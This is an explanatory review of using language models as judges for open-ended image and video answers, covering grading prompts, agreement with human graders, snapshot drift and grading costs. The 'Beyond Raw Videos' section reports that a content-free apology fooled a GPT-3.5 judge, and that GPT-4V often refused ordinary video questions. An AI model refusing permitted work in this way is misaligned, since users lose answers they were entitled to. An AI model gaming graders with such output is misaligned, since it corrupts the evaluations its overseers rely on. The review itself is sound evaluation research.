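# Closed AI models as judges of open-ended multimodal answers: cost, reproducibility and changing scores

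## How a judge model grades an open-ended answer about an image or video

A multimodal language model takes images or video frames together with text, and replies in text. Developers test such models on collections of questions about images and videos. When a question comes with a list of options, a few lines of code can mark the reply by checking the chosen letter against the key. An open-ended answer is free text written without such a list, and simple matching mostly fails on it. For example, "A man ironing on the roof of a taxi" and "someone pressing shirts on top of a yellow cab" could both correctly describe the same photograph, but they share almost no words.

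Since 2023 many developers have used a second language model, called a judge, to grade answers. The judge returns a score, a verdict such as yes or no, or a preference between two answers. It is usually stronger than the model being tested. Developers often use it through an API, which lets a program send text to a company's servers and get text back for a fee.

### One answer from start to finish

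*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes its full grading prompt, so it is easy to follow how an answer is graded. In this test, OpenAI's GPT-4 grades answers to 218 questions about 200 images.

In one example, a model sees an image of an equation with two solutions, −1 and −5, and must answer the question "What is x in the equation?" The judge compares the model's answer with a reference answer, which the test's creators supplied in advance and treat as correct. Here the reference answer is "−1 AND −5". AND means that full credit requires both parts, while OR would mean that either part is enough.

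The model under test receives the image and the question and writes, for example, "x = −1". A script then pastes the question, the reference answer and the model's answer into a grading prompt, a fixed block of instructions sent to the judge with every answer. The prompt does not include the image. Yu and colleagues' instructions set a scale from 0.0 (totally wrong) to 1.0 (totally right) in steps of 0.1. Seven worked examples follow, and five of them use this same equation. The answer "x = 3" scores 0.0, either solution alone scores 0.5, and both solutions together score 1.0. The answer "x = −5 or 5" also scores 0.5, so the wrong extra solution does not lower the score. The other two examples are long explanations of a meme about the names of Iceland and Greenland. The one that covers the misleading names but leaves out the joke about trust issues scores 0.4, and the one that covers both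 scores 1.0.

The prompt ends with the new question, reference answer and model answer in the same layout as the examples, with the score left blank for GPT-4 to fill in. GPT-4 should give "x = −1" a score of 0.5, since the examples contain exactly that case. Most answers don't match an example, and Yu and colleagues wrote no general rule for partial credit, so GPT-4 has to infer one from the examples. This makes the test easy to extend to new kinds of question, but it also leaves much of the marking standard unwritten and dependent on GPT-4.

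The script reads the number from the reply, stores it as $s_i$, and moves on to the next question. After all $N$ questions it computes the total:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i}{N} \times 100\%$$

The benchmark has 218 questions, so the half credit for "x = −1" adds about 0.23 percentage points to the model's total. Yu and colleagues also score each ability, such as reading text in the image, by averaging over the questions that require it.

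### Two other designs from 2023

A few months before MM-Vet, *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-Bench along with the model LLaVA. The benchmark's judge was a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text, so it received a written description in place of each image. For one set of photographs, the description consisted of existing captions and object coordinates. For a harder set, people wrote detailed descriptions by hand.

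In this design, GPT-4 first answers the question itself from the description, and Liu and colleagues treat that answer as a rough upper bound on what a model could achieve. Then, as the judge, GPT-4 receives the question, the description, its own answer and the tested model's. It rates each answer from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and explains the ratings. The published figure is the tested model's score relative to GPT-4's, so a 6 against an 8 gives 75%. LLaVA's 85.1% on the first set of photographs is a relative score of this kind, not the percentage of its answers that were correct.

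Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2023) applied the method to video in *Video-ChatGPT*, using GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, as the judge. In one of their tests, the judge rates answers from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as correctness and the order of events. Another test uses existing collections of video questions with short reference answers. Wu (2024), in *FreeVA*, described the metrics from this second test as the ones commonly used for video question answering.

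The question-answering test runs in two stages. *Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Video-based Conversational Models*, a guide from Maaz's university, MBZUAI, gives the commands for each. First, the model under test answers every question, and a script saves the answers in a file. A second script then sends the saved answers to GPT-3.5 for grading. Anyone who has the file can grade the same answers again later, with the same judge or a different one.

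*Track 1*, a page from a 2024 competition on long videos, includes a full grading prompt modelled on this test. The prompt contains the question, the correct answer and the predicted answer, with an instruction to accept synonyms and paraphrases. The judge must reply with only a yes or no and a whole number from 0 to 5, in a fixed format that a script can read, but the sample reply at the end of the prompt has a score of 4.8. The script uses the replies to calculate each model's accuracy, which is the percentage of yes verdicts, and its average score.

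Maaz and colleagues describe the scale as 1 to 5, but a scale that starts at 0 fits their results better. They report that the model Video-LLaMA had 12.4% accuracy and an average score of 1.1 on the ActivityNet-QA collection. If the lowest score were 1, the answers that GPT-3.5 marked as correct would have averaged only about 2 out of 5.

### One answer at a time, or two side by side

MM-Vet and the Video-ChatGPT test grade each answer alone. The alternative is to show the judge two answers to the same question and ask which is better. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists both forms and a less common one in which the judge ranks several answers from best to worst. LLaVA-Bench combines the first two forms by putting both answers in one prompt but giving each its own score.

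In a typical comparison, the judge replies "first", "second" or "tie". Judges can show position bias, favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Judge Anything* (2025) therefore included runs with the two answers swapped. It also repeated each judgment three times and took the majority verdict.

Judge models seem to be better at comparing answers than at scoring them individually. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), a vision-capable version of GPT-4 came closer to human judgments when choosing between two answers than when scoring one. But a preference doesn't measure how good either answer is, and the preferred answer may only be the less wrong of the two. The developer also needs the rival model's answers to every question.

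A score for a single answer is easier to reuse than a side-by-side comparison. A developer can compare it with a score from last year's paper without running last year's model, provided the judge applied the same standard both times. If the judge has become harsher since then, the new model looks worse than it is, whereas in a side-by-side comparison the extra harshness affects both answers.

### With the image and without it

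All three designs from 2023 use a text-only judge, which receives the question, the answer and a reference answer or caption, but not the image. The judge can therefore check an answer only against what somebody wrote down. For example, one LLaVA-Bench photograph shows an open fridge, and its description lists a box of strawberries and three yogurts: a large non-fat one, a blueberry one, and a small cup whose flavour the writer could not make out. LLaVA answered yes when asked whether the fridge contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt. Liu and colleagues count this as a mistake, saying that the fridge contains yogurt and strawberries but no strawberry yogurt. However, a judge with only the description could not rule out that the third cup was strawberry. A text-only judge also cannot distinguish an invented detail from one that is in the picture but missing from the description.

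Short reference answers give the judge even less to check against, and a one-word reference answer gives it no grounds to object to invented details. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, point out that the reference answers in the usual video collections are single words. In one of their examples, a model described the first half of a clip correctly and then added the phrase "I'm not scared of space", which had no basis in the video.

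A vision judge also receives the image or video frames. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) uses one on the photographs in LLaVA-Bench. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, receives the picture and two answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for detail. The judge doesn't have to rely on a written description, but it can still misinterpret the image. With video, it may also receive only part of the content. GPT-4V accepts only still images, so when Zhang and colleagues had it write captions for videos, they gave it ten evenly spaced frames from each, which left out anything that happened between those frames.

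A vision judge can also read an image correctly but fail to use what it read when grading. Park and colleagues tested for this by changing visual details in correct answers, such as a colour, a count or a position, while leaving the reasoning intact. A judge erred if it failed to score the correct answer above the altered one. They then asked the judge the visual question directly to check whether it could read the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, erred in 30.5% of comparisons. In 14.0% of comparisons it also got the direct question wrong, so it had probably misread the image. In 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still failed to prefer the correct answer. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, erred in 23.5% of comparisons, including 14.1% where it could read the image. Large closed models may well do better, so these exact rates should not be applied to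 them.

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatGPT, working from detailed captions, with GPT-4V, working from the video frames. Both graded pairs of answers about 490 videos on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's average score was 2.9 and GPT-4V's was 3.5, with a moderate correlation of 0.47 between their scores. Excluding ties, they preferred the same answer in a little over 70% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The gap in scores can't be attributed entirely to the use of captions instead of frames, because the judges were different models and ChatGPT also had a reference answer. GPT-4V had also written the captions that ChatGPT used, which probably made their scores more similar than independent captions would have.

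### Closed judges, open-weight judges and their names

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns input into output. Developers can use a closed judge, such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, only through a company's API, and outsiders cannot obtain its weights. An open-weight judge has weights that anyone can download, store and run on their own machines. Maaz and colleagues used one, Vicuna-1.5, to repeat their five-aspect grading.

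To use a closed judge, a developer writes a model name into the grading script. The name can be a snapshot, which usually includes a date and is meant to refer to one fixed model, or an alias, which the provider can point to a new model. *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces part of the company's table of model names at the time. The alias gpt-3.5-turbo then pointed to the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, and OpenAI announced that it would point to gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 from 11 December 2023. An unedited script that used the alias would therefore call one judge in November and another by the end of December. Wu warned video researchers about this problem, since the default version of GPT-3.5 behind their scores had been changing over time.

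A model name without a date isn't necessarily an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same name format, is itself a snapshot. The list of "all available snapshots and aliases" on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page has only one entry, the undated gpt-6-astra.

A score depends on the serving platform as well as the model snapshot. The platform is the hardware, software and settings a company uses to run a model for its customers. The same model can run on more than one platform. For example, Anthropic offers claude-sonnet-4-6 through its own API, and Amazon offers it through Bedrock. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model name, but the platform can change, including the filters that screen for unsafe content and the step that picks each next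 word from the model's probabilities. These updates occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. If a previously stable snapshot starts to behave differently, Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause.

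## Why developers use a strong model as the judge

The case for judge models rests on four claims. Free-text answers show abilities that multiple-choice questions hide. Word matching misgrades those answers. People grade them well, but too slowly and expensively for developers to repeat the grading for every new version of a model. And a strong model agrees with people closely enough to replace them. The evidence against word matching is strong, though a slightly looser matching rule does surprisingly well on short answers. Agreement with people varies so much between tasks that no single figure can show whether a model can replace human graders.

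### What a list of options hides

Some tasks no longer test the intended skill when the model is given answers to choose from. *MLLM-Bench* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects 420 questions about images, many of them with no single correct answer. One shows an old bicycle and asks what it needs before anyone can ride it. The grading criteria list the front tyre, chain, pedal, handlebar and seat. If the model had four lists of parts to choose from, it could check each list against the picture without having to notice a missing chain unprompted. Another question shows a game and asks for code that reproduces it, which is hard to turn into a multiple-choice question.

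Options can also give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone. On MMMU-Pro, a test about images with ten options per question, it was right 51% of the time without the image or the question, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

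That doesn't mean half of a typical model's MMMU-Pro score comes from such shortcuts, because Qwen3-4B had been trained on the patterns in the options. On MMLU-Pro, a text-only test, it reached 41% with that training and 23% without it. A model that is given the question may also answer it without using the patterns. A more direct test is to ask the same questions with and without options. When Chandak and colleagues did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions in text, removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20% across models and changed the order of the models. They didn't repeat the comparison with images, but there is no obvious reason why images would remove the advantage of having the correct answer in a list.

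### Correct answers that word matching rejects

Visual question answering had an automatic metric long before it had judge models. In VQAv2, a widely used collection, each question comes with answers from ten people, and a script counts how many of them are identical to the model's answer after some tidying of the text. Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024), in *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, give the score for an answer with $m$ matches as

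$$\min(1,\; 0.3m)$$

One match therefore earns 0.3, and four or more earn full marks.

One VQAv2 question asks "What is ironic about this photo?" The reference answers include "boat on dry land" and "boat is out of water". The model BLIP-2 correctly answered "there is a boat on the street", but none of the ten people who wrote reference answers had used those words, so $m = 0$ and the answer scored zero. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2024) gives this example and reports a study in which five people marked each of about 22,100 answers. Exact matching gave less than half marks to 16% of the answers even though at least four of the five people accepted them. It gave a high mark to an answer that people rejected in under 2% of cases.

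Mañas and colleagues then sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by cause. About a third were answers to questions with several valid answers, such as what a pair of ski sticks is for. Many others differed from the reference in their level of detail or used a synonym. In 8% of cases, the people who had accepted the answer were wrong.

Mañas and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with human markers better overall than exact matching did. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the reference answers and the model's answer, and compared its ratings with the human marks using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-3.5 reached 0.69 and exact matching 0.60. But exact matching came slightly closer to the human marks in three of the nine combinations of model and question set. All three involved an older kind of model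 that was wrong more often, and GPT-3.5 accepted some of its wrong answers. When grading an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?", GPT-3.5 accepted "sink".

Exact matching became much worse once models began to reply in sentences. LLaVA scored 0% on VQAv2 in Ging and colleagues' test, although many of its answers were reasonable. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V, to use short words or phrases where possible. The official script gave it 32%, which rose to 88% when people corrected the script's mistakes. The script was also almost no help in finding the best model. Across 12 models, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with those of a GPT-4o judge whose grades closely matched human ones.

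There is a cheap repair, however. Instead of requiring the whole answer to match, a script can check whether it contains a reference answer. Ging and colleagues compared several metrics with human marks on VQAv2:

| Metric | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.525 |
| Answer contains the reference | 0.906 |
| Llama 2 as judge, with five worked examples | 0.919 |
| GPT-4 as judge, with ten worked examples | 0.972 |

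The looser rule performs nearly as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. So for short reference answers, much of the criticism of word matching applies only to exact matching. But the looser rule gives full credit to a model that lists five possible answers if one of them is right. It also stops working when references are long. Zhang and colleagues found that answers in MM-Vet average 63 words, and no model will reproduce a passage that long word for word.

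### Turning open questions into multiple choice

Zhang and colleagues accept that word matching fails, but they propose multiple-choice questions as an alternative to a judge. Their system, AutoConverter, keeps the image, the question and the correct answer, and adds three wrong options. GPT-4o performs every step. Several copies each propose wrong options based on one kind of mistake, such as misreading the image or reasoning badly. Another copy reviews the proposals, the proposers revise them, and a selector picks the hardest three. A checker then gives a confidence rating from 1 to 5 that only one option is correct. If the rating is below 4, GPT-4o rewrites the options, up to three times.

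In one geometry question, AB is the diameter of a circle, AC is 8 inches and BC is 15 inches, and the model must find the radius, which is 8.5 inches. AutoConverter's wrong options included 23, which a model would get by adding the two lengths, 17, which is the diameter, and 9.5, which a model would get by halving 17 incorrectly. These are better wrong options than random numbers, and AutoConverter's options were about as hard for models as those written by people, or harder.

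The main advantage is that anyone can grade answers to the multiple-choice questions with a few lines of code and get the same score every time. GPT-4o writes the options once and takes no part in grading, so a new version of it can't change the scores. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build VMCBench, which has 9,018 questions from 20 existing datasets.

Some of those questions are faulty. Six doctoral students checked every question the checker had rated below 5, and a sample of 1,101 of the 8,151 top-rated ones. About 5% of that sample was faulty. Zhang and colleagues removed the errors they found, but nobody checked the other 7,050 top-rated questions, and at the same rate roughly 350 of them would be faulty. More than half of the errors in the full check came from wrong answers in the original collections, and those answers would mislead a judge too.

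The larger loss is that multiple choice changes what the test measures. A model that picks 8.5 from four numbers may have ruled out the others, and random guessing earns 25%. Partial credit disappears, so the answer "x = −1", which earns half marks in MM-Vet, earns nothing. Wrong options may also be easier to spot when a model writes them. Chandak and colleagues found that shortcuts became more useful, relative to chance, when GPT-4 Turbo added options to an older text test. They didn't test VMCBench, so it may or may not share the problem, and AutoConverter's reviewing steps could help. Multiple choice is still a sensible replacement for a judge when a question has one short answer, but it can't grade a description, a piece of advice or a program.

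### How long people take

Human grading is possible for a small test. Chandak and colleagues' graders, who could search the web and use a calculator, spent a little over a minute on each answer. At one minute each, a person could grade MM-Vet's 218 answers in less than four hours. But each new version of the model writes new answers, so the grading has to start again. Twenty versions would take a single grader about 73 hours, with nobody checking for mistakes.

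More careful grading takes longer. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) required 289 hours of work from nine doctoral students, who compared pairs of answers on several criteria, with three students on each pair. After the researchers discarded unclear cases, 425 questions remained. Anyone can use those labels to test a new judge, but not to grade a new model's answers.

Volunteers cost less, but their votes can come in slowly. In *WILDVISION*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a website where visitors chatted with two unnamed models about an image and voted for the better reply. The site collected 8,076 votes in 102 days, or about 80 a day. At that rate, visitors would have needed about four months to make the 10,000 comparisons that GPT-4o made for the paper's automatic benchmark.

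People also disagree with each other. On 100 of the website's comparisons, two experts agreed with the visitors' votes 72.5% of the time on average. Any judge that learns to imitate one group of people will disagree with another, so 100% agreement with people is the wrong target.

### How closely judges agree with people

Two graders who toss coins will agree half the time on which of two answers is better. Researchers therefore often correct for chance:

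$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both have this form and differ only in how they estimate $p_e$.

The best-known figure in favour of judges is the rank correlation of 0.94 between WildVision-Bench's ordering of models and the ordering from human votes. WildVision-Bench, the automatic benchmark from Lu and colleagues, has 500 questions from visitors to their website. GPT-4o compares each model's answer with one from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and chooses one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. These verdicts give each model a score, which determines its rank.

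Single verdicts are much less reliable than the ranking. In an earlier check by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4V agreed with visitors 78% of the time (a kappa of 0.56) when the only choice was between the two answers, but 57% of the time when it could also call a tie or reject both. The ranking is more reliable because scattered errors cancel out over 500 questions. The models were also so unequal, with scores from 5.5 to 89.4, that even a poor judge could tell them apart.

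Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Visitors ranked Google's Gemini Pro Vision level with the fifth-best model, ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, but GPT-4o ranked it behind both. Gemini's answers averaged 66 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 120 for Sonnet and 97 for Haiku, so a bias toward longer answers in GPT-4o's judgments may explain part of the difference.

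*MLLM-as-a-Judge* tested both forms of grading on answers to questions from 14 datasets, with six of its authors as the human graders. In side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4V chose the same answer as people 77.3% of the time with ties excluded and 63.6% with ties included. When it scored single answers from 1 to 5, its scores had a correlation of 0.490 with human scores overall, but 0.326 on questions from MM-Vet. Google's Gemini had a lower overall correlation, 0.304, partly because it gave nearly every answer about 4 points.

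The figures of 0.773 for comparisons and 0.490 for separate scores use different units, so the gap between them makes the advantage of comparisons look larger than it is. Random guessing would score 0.5 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Correcting the first figure for chance, with $p_o = 0.773$ and $p_e = 0.5$, gives about 0.55, which is not far above 0.49. *GenArena* (2026) provides a fairer test because it measured both methods by how often the judge picked the same winner as people, and direct comparison consistently beat separate scores. However, its judges graded generated images and videos, so the result supports the same conclusion for text answers only indirectly.

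Later judges have not come steadily closer to full agreement, partly because each study uses new and often harder questions. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the best judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the right answer from a pair 72% of the time. Xiong and colleagues tested whether 25 models could judge one criterion at a time, for example by preferring one answer for completeness and the other for accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on open-ended answers, with about 70% of its single verdicts correct, but it got every criterion right on only 32.78% of questions.

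That last figure is less bad than it looks, because each question had a little over three criteria on average, and a judge with a 70% chance of being right on each would get them all right about 30% of the time. Xiong and colleagues had also removed every pair of answers where three strong models agreed on which was better overall, so only hard cases remained. But developers often use judges on such cases, when two versions of a model are close.

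Results from 2026 range from near-human agreement to no agreement. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), the judge received the same images, audio or video as the tested model and decided whether its answer was correct. The judge agreed with people on 70.8% of all answers and on 66.5% of those about images. Since both the judge and the people accepted slightly more than half of all answers, they would agree on about 50% by chance, and agreement corrected for chance is 0.41. *VisionQ* (2026) asked judges to compare the outputs of computer vision methods. The strongest judge matched experts on 68.6% of questions, compared with 32.2% expected by chance. It got one in five questions wrong even when both human raters agreed with the published verdict.

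*MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws in what a user gives them, had much better results with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The panel's agreement with the human majority was 0.77 in one category and 0.71 in another, after correcting for chance. The people's agreement with one another was 0.76 overall, so the panel had little room to improve. In *MMDS-Bench* (2026), which covers exchanges on social media, the same judges did well at scoring reasoning about how people's stances related to each other, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.93 with human scores. They did only moderately well at scoring models' understanding of single messages, where some correlations fell below 0.5.

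Telling the judge what to look for helps. Ge and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo one to three criteria for each question, such as an acceptable range for a woman's height. Its choices then matched the majority of four volunteers 88.02% of the time, up from 82.80% without the criteria. A text-only GPT-4 that received captions, object positions and the criteria reached 83.16%, so seeing the image also helped.

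Checking a judge against other judges is not enough without a comparison with people, because two judges can share the same mistakes. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), scores from four OpenAI and Google models had correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 with one another. But judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade work produced by AI agents. On visual work, Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.866 with GPT-5.4's scores but −0.259 with human scores. On text, the correlation with human scores was 0.790. The human check covered only 24 items of each kind, so the negative correlation could easily be zero in a larger sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between text and visual work.

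### An apology that scored above real answers

All these figures are for particular judges, and *Beyond Raw Videos* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly a weaker one can fail. On the five-aspect Video-ChatGPT test, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, Xu and colleagues submitted a stock apology that contained no information about any video, such as "Sorry, I can't help with identifying or making assumptions about content in videos." They compared its scores with those of GPT-4V and LLaMA-VID, an open video model, and then repeated the grading with GPT-4 as the judge.

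| Aspect | Apology, GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4V, GPT-3.5 judge | LLaMA-VID, GPT-3.5 judge | Apology, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Detail | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.01 |
| Context | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.02 |
| Order of events | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Consistency | 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.12 |

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the apology beat both real models on correctness, context and the order of events. With GPT-4, its scores fell almost to zero on every aspect except consistency, where it scored 2.12, close to LLaMA-VID's 2.3. GPT-4 may have given it some credit there because the apology was repeated word for word. In addition to using the better judge, Xu and colleagues added a filter that removes answers containing "sorry" or "apologize".

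The problem affected real models too, since GPT-4V often gave refusals of this kind. On understanding the order of events, GPT-3.5 as the judge scored GPT-4V well above LLaMA-VID, by 3.4 to 2.5, but GPT-4 as the judge scored GPT-4V lower, by 1.6 to 1.9. The apologies in GPT-4V's answers probably account for some of that reversal.

### When a small model may be enough

Chandak and colleagues argue that whether a judge should be the strongest model available depends on what it has to do. Without a reference answer, the judge must work out whether an answer is correct, which can be as hard as answering the question. With one, it only has to decide whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. They call this easier task answer matching.

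They tested judges with and without a reference answer on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer reliably. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached a chance-corrected agreement with the program of 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A version of Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer, well above DeepSeek-V3 without it.

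Questions with answers in ordinary language gave a similar result. People graded 800 answers from each of two text tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Qwen3-4B, given the reference answers, agreed with the human graders almost as well as they agreed with each other. Large models without the references did worse, and more than 80% of the errors Chandak and colleagues examined came from accepting wrong answers. Changing the model that compared answers with the references also had little effect on the ranking of the tested models.

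By contrast, GPT-3.5 had a reference answer for every video question and still gave high marks to an apology for not answering, probably in large part because it is an older model. Chandak and colleagues say that answer matching has become reliable only with recent models. Llama 2 7B Chat, from July 2023, agreed with human graders about as poorly as multiple choice did. A small model from 2025 can match answers better than a much larger one from 2023. The tasks also differed, since GPT-3.5 had to rate qualities such as detail on a scale, while Qwen3 only had to say whether an answer matched.

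Answer matching has limits that matter for images and video. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with one correct answer that a model could reach without seeing the options, which removed more than half of the original questions. Many open-ended questions about a picture would fail the same filter. The bicycle question has several good answers, and a request to describe a scene has thousands. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a model tries to fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once. It would be unwise to assume that a small recent matcher handles a stock apology better than GPT-3.5 did until someone tests it.

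For short factual answers, a developer has little reason to pay for the strongest closed judge and can use a small matcher or a looser string rule instead. A strong judge is easier to justify when the answer is long or the reference covers only part of what a good answer could include. Some developers have trained open-weight models specifically for that kind of grading.

### Ranking models and measuring them

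A judge can rank models in the same order as people do and still give every model the wrong score. Suppose people would give three models 40, 50 and 60 points out of 100, and a lenient judge gives them 60, 70 and 80. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but each score is 20 points too high. Two judges can also differ in this way. In Zhang and colleagues' test, two snapshots of GPT-4o ranked 12 models identically but gave scores about 6% apart.

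A developer choosing the better of two new versions only needs the judge to rank them correctly, but a claim that a model scores 70 on a test depends on the level of the score. The 0.94 correlation for WildVision-Bench supports using a judge to compare versions, but provides very little evidence that the level of its scores is right.

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found that vision judges could order answers correctly while giving them unreliable scores. It used conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts a range around each score so that the human score falls inside it a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. A narrow range means the score is informative. With one judge and one method, the ranges were 4.5 times narrower for a well-defined captioning task with several human ratings per caption than for a mixture of 14 visual tasks. The paper recommends using absolute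 scores where the ranges are narrow and comparisons where they are wide.

Comparisons can't completely replace scores, though. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated mobile apps, ranks models by having a judge put their screens in order, because separate scores drift between sessions and are often the same for close candidates. It also kept separate scores from 1 to 5, and no model scored above 3.0, which the ranking alone could not have shown.

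## What grading costs and how cost limits the size of test sets

The provider of a closed judge charges for every call, usually about a cent or less. The total grows because developers grade answers to the same questions again for every new version of a model, often several times per version and sometimes with more than one judge.

### The price of a grading run

Let $Q$ be the number of questions, $M$ the number of models or checkpoints (saved versions of one model from different points in its training), $R$ the number of times the judge grades each answer, and $J$ the number of judges. The total cost is

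$$C = Q \times M \times R \times J \times c$$

where $c$ is the average price of one call. Providers charge by the token, with one rate for what the judge receives and a higher one for what it writes:

$$c = p_{\text{in}}\,(t_{\text{text}} + t_{\text{image}}) + p_{\text{out}}\,t_{\text{out}}$$

The text tokens cover the instructions, any worked examples, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. For a text-only judge, $t_{\text{image}}$ is zero. The output tokens cover the score, any explanation and any reasoning the judge does first. Google, for example, includes "thinking tokens" in its output price.

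Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints and grades each answer five times with one judge. That takes 21,800 calls for MM-Vet's 218 questions and 500,000 for a test set of 5,000 questions. Assume each call sends 1,000 tokens of text and returns 200, enough for a score and a short explanation. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in early December 2026. Each call therefore costs $0.008, split equally between input and output, so the smaller run costs about $174 and the larger one $4,000.

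A vision judge costs more because images also count as input. Google's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, a price page from 2025, counts an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as 1,290 tokens. Other providers count images differently, but this is good enough for an estimate. The table applies Google's figure to three Anthropic models and to GPT-6.2 Astra, using the rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

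| Judge | Input / output price per million tokens | 21,800 calls, text only | 500,000 calls, text only | 500,000 calls, with an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $4 | $100 | $165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $174 | $4,000 | $6,580 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $349 | $8,000 | $13,160 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | $15 / $75 | $654 | $15,000 | $24,675 |

Developers can often pay less than this. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, which suits grading because nobody is waiting for the reply. It also charges a twentieth of the usual input price when Opus 5.5 reuses text from a recent call, so a long set of fixed instructions costs little after the first use.

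Video, however, makes grading more expensive. According to Google's 2025 page, video uses 258 tokens per second, or 15,480 for a one-minute clip. At $4 per million tokens, the clip would add about six cents to each call, nearly eight times the price of the whole text-only call. Over 500,000 calls, it would add about $31,000. A text-only judge avoids that charge, but someone still has to supply a reference answer or caption.

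It is easy to forget to budget for repeated grading. Grading the 20 checkpoints once on 218 questions costs about $35 with Opus 5.5, and would take a person roughly 73 hours. Grading them five times with Opus 5.5 costs about $175. *MM-Vet v2* (2024) graded every answer five times because GPT-4's scores varied slightly between gradings.

### What a small test set costs in precision

A small set is cheap to grade, but its score depends more on which questions happened to be in it. To see how much, treat the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. If a model answers a share $p$ of them correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

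$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Q}} \approx \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{Q}} \quad \text{when } p \text{ is near } 0.5$$

The standard error is 3.4 percentage points for 218 questions and 0.7 for 5,000. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the score on the whole pool. A model that gets 50% on 218 questions could plausibly get anything from 43% to 57% on the pool. With 5,000 questions, the range is about 48.6% to 51.4%.

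Extra precision is expensive because grading cost rises in proportion to the number of questions, while the error falls only with the square root of that number. Going from 218 questions to 5,000 multiplies the cost by 23 and divides the error by a little less than five.

The formula is for right-or-wrong scores, and partial credit usually makes the error smaller. A model that earns 0.5 on every question has the same average as one that earns 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest, but its scores don't vary. For MM-Vet, 3.4 points is therefore close to the worst case. Asking several questions about the same image makes the error larger. If a model misreads the image, it may lose points on all of them, so they provide less information than the same number of questions about different images.

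Repeated grading averages out variation in the judge but leaves this sampling error unchanged. MM-Vet v2 gives GPT-4o a score of 71.0 ± 0.2, where the 0.2 is the variation between five gradings of the same answers. The score would probably vary a good deal more with different questions. For the price of grading 218 answers five times, a developer could grade 1,090 answers once and reduce the standard error to 1.5 points, but someone would first have to write another 872 questions.

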